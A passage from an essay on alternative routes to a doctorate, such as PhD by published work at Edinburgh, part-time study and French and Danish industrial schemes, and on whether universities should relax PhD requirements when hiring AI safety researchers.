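A student who quits a PhD after three years keeps the papers and the skills but doesn't have the degree that most faculty searches require.

### Shorter and combined routes

In Britain, people who have already published research can sometimes submit it for a PhD by published work. They write a long commentary that connects the papers, and examiners question them on it as they would on an ordinary thesis. Registration often lasts a year or less. American universities rarely offer this, but an American department that requires a PhD would normally accept one from Britain.

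The University of Edinburgh, for example, has limited its degree to people who graduated from it at least five years ago and staff who have worked there for at least three years, though the rules may have changed. Applicants need at least five years as active researchers. They submit one or two books or at least six refereed papers, none more than ten years old, with a critical review of 10,000 to 25,000 words. They must show that they made a major contribution to any co-authored paper. Cambridge has a similar degree for people who already hold a Cambridge qualification.

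These rules could suit a staff engineer at Edinburgh who regularly writes papers with the group. Five years of research is about as long as a PhD, so the route doesn't save much time, but the engineer earns a salary throughout and doesn't have to commit to the degree at the start. Ruth, the imaginary applicant with four conference papers, would need at least two more papers. An engineer named only in the acknowledgments couldn't use the route.

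Staff can also register for an ordinary doctorate while they work. This is the usual arrangement in computing in Germany, where a professor employs the student as a researcher and the student normally needs a master's degree first. However, the professor may have hired the student for a particular project, and *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* advises against such posts because they remove the freedom that makes a doctorate attractive. In Britain and the United States, a staff engineer doing this needs a supervisor, a place on the program and an employer who agrees, preferably in writing, to count some of the research as part of the job.

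Part-time doctorates at Oxford typically last six to eight years, compared with three or four full-time. Someone starting in 2027 would finish between 2033 and 2035, so this route makes sense mainly for people who already do useful safety research and would keep doing it anyway.

France and Denmark have national schemes for industry-based doctorates. A company employs the student for three years with a public subsidy, and a university supervises the research and awards the degree. The French scheme, CIFRE, requires applicants to have a master's degree. These arrangements can solve the problem of access to models and computing, but the company has a say in the topic and may want to delay publication. Before starting, a safety researcher should agree with the company on what the thesis can disclose, especially if it might embarrass the company.

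### Should universities relax the requirement?

One argument for relaxing the PhD requirement is that there are too few supervisors. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academia is "not hurting for students" in AI safety. A commenter on Gleave's essay worried that academics willing to supervise those students keep leaving for industry. Experienced researchers at companies and nonprofits could supervise some of them, and some of the best of these researchers have no doctorate. They also bring recent knowledge of how companies build and test AI systems.

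Another commenter proposed recruiting more people who already have PhDs into AI safety. Many mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists could make that move without any change in the rules, so a department can reply that it has other people to hire. That is a good answer for most professorships, but it is less convincing when a department wants someone who has tested the largest unreleased models, because few academics have had the chance.

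A committee can judge an applicant's methods better by looking for baselines and repeated runs in their papers than by requiring a PhD. Supporters of the requirement can argue that professors train other researchers, and that a supervisor who never had a close mentor may pass on the gaps in method that Gleave complains about. The department could also reduce this risk by adding a second supervisor who has examined dissertations before.

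Public trust is another reason to keep it. Transformer argues that scientists earn much of the public's confidence through peer review, credentials and years of training, and that AI safety researchers gave up some of this when they built their own institutions. In a Pew survey, the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public interest, but the survey doesn't show that this confidence depends on doctorates. Peer review also addresses the worry about trust more directly, since a degree can't show whether a particular finding is right.

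I would take the risk of favoritism more seriously.

The AI safety community is small, and many of its members are friends or former colleagues. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for his own team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows. A vague "equivalent experience" clause could let a committee accept people it knows and reject strangers with equally good records.

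Universities could reduce that risk by defining what counts as equivalent to a PhD. Edinburgh has already had to do this for its PhD by published work, which requires a minimum number of refereed papers, a commentary that ties them together and an account of what the candidate contributed. A department could ask job applicants without doctorates for the same evidence. Most people whose record consists of forum posts or confidential company research would still fail, but a committee could consider someone's six good papers without that person first enrolling for a degree.
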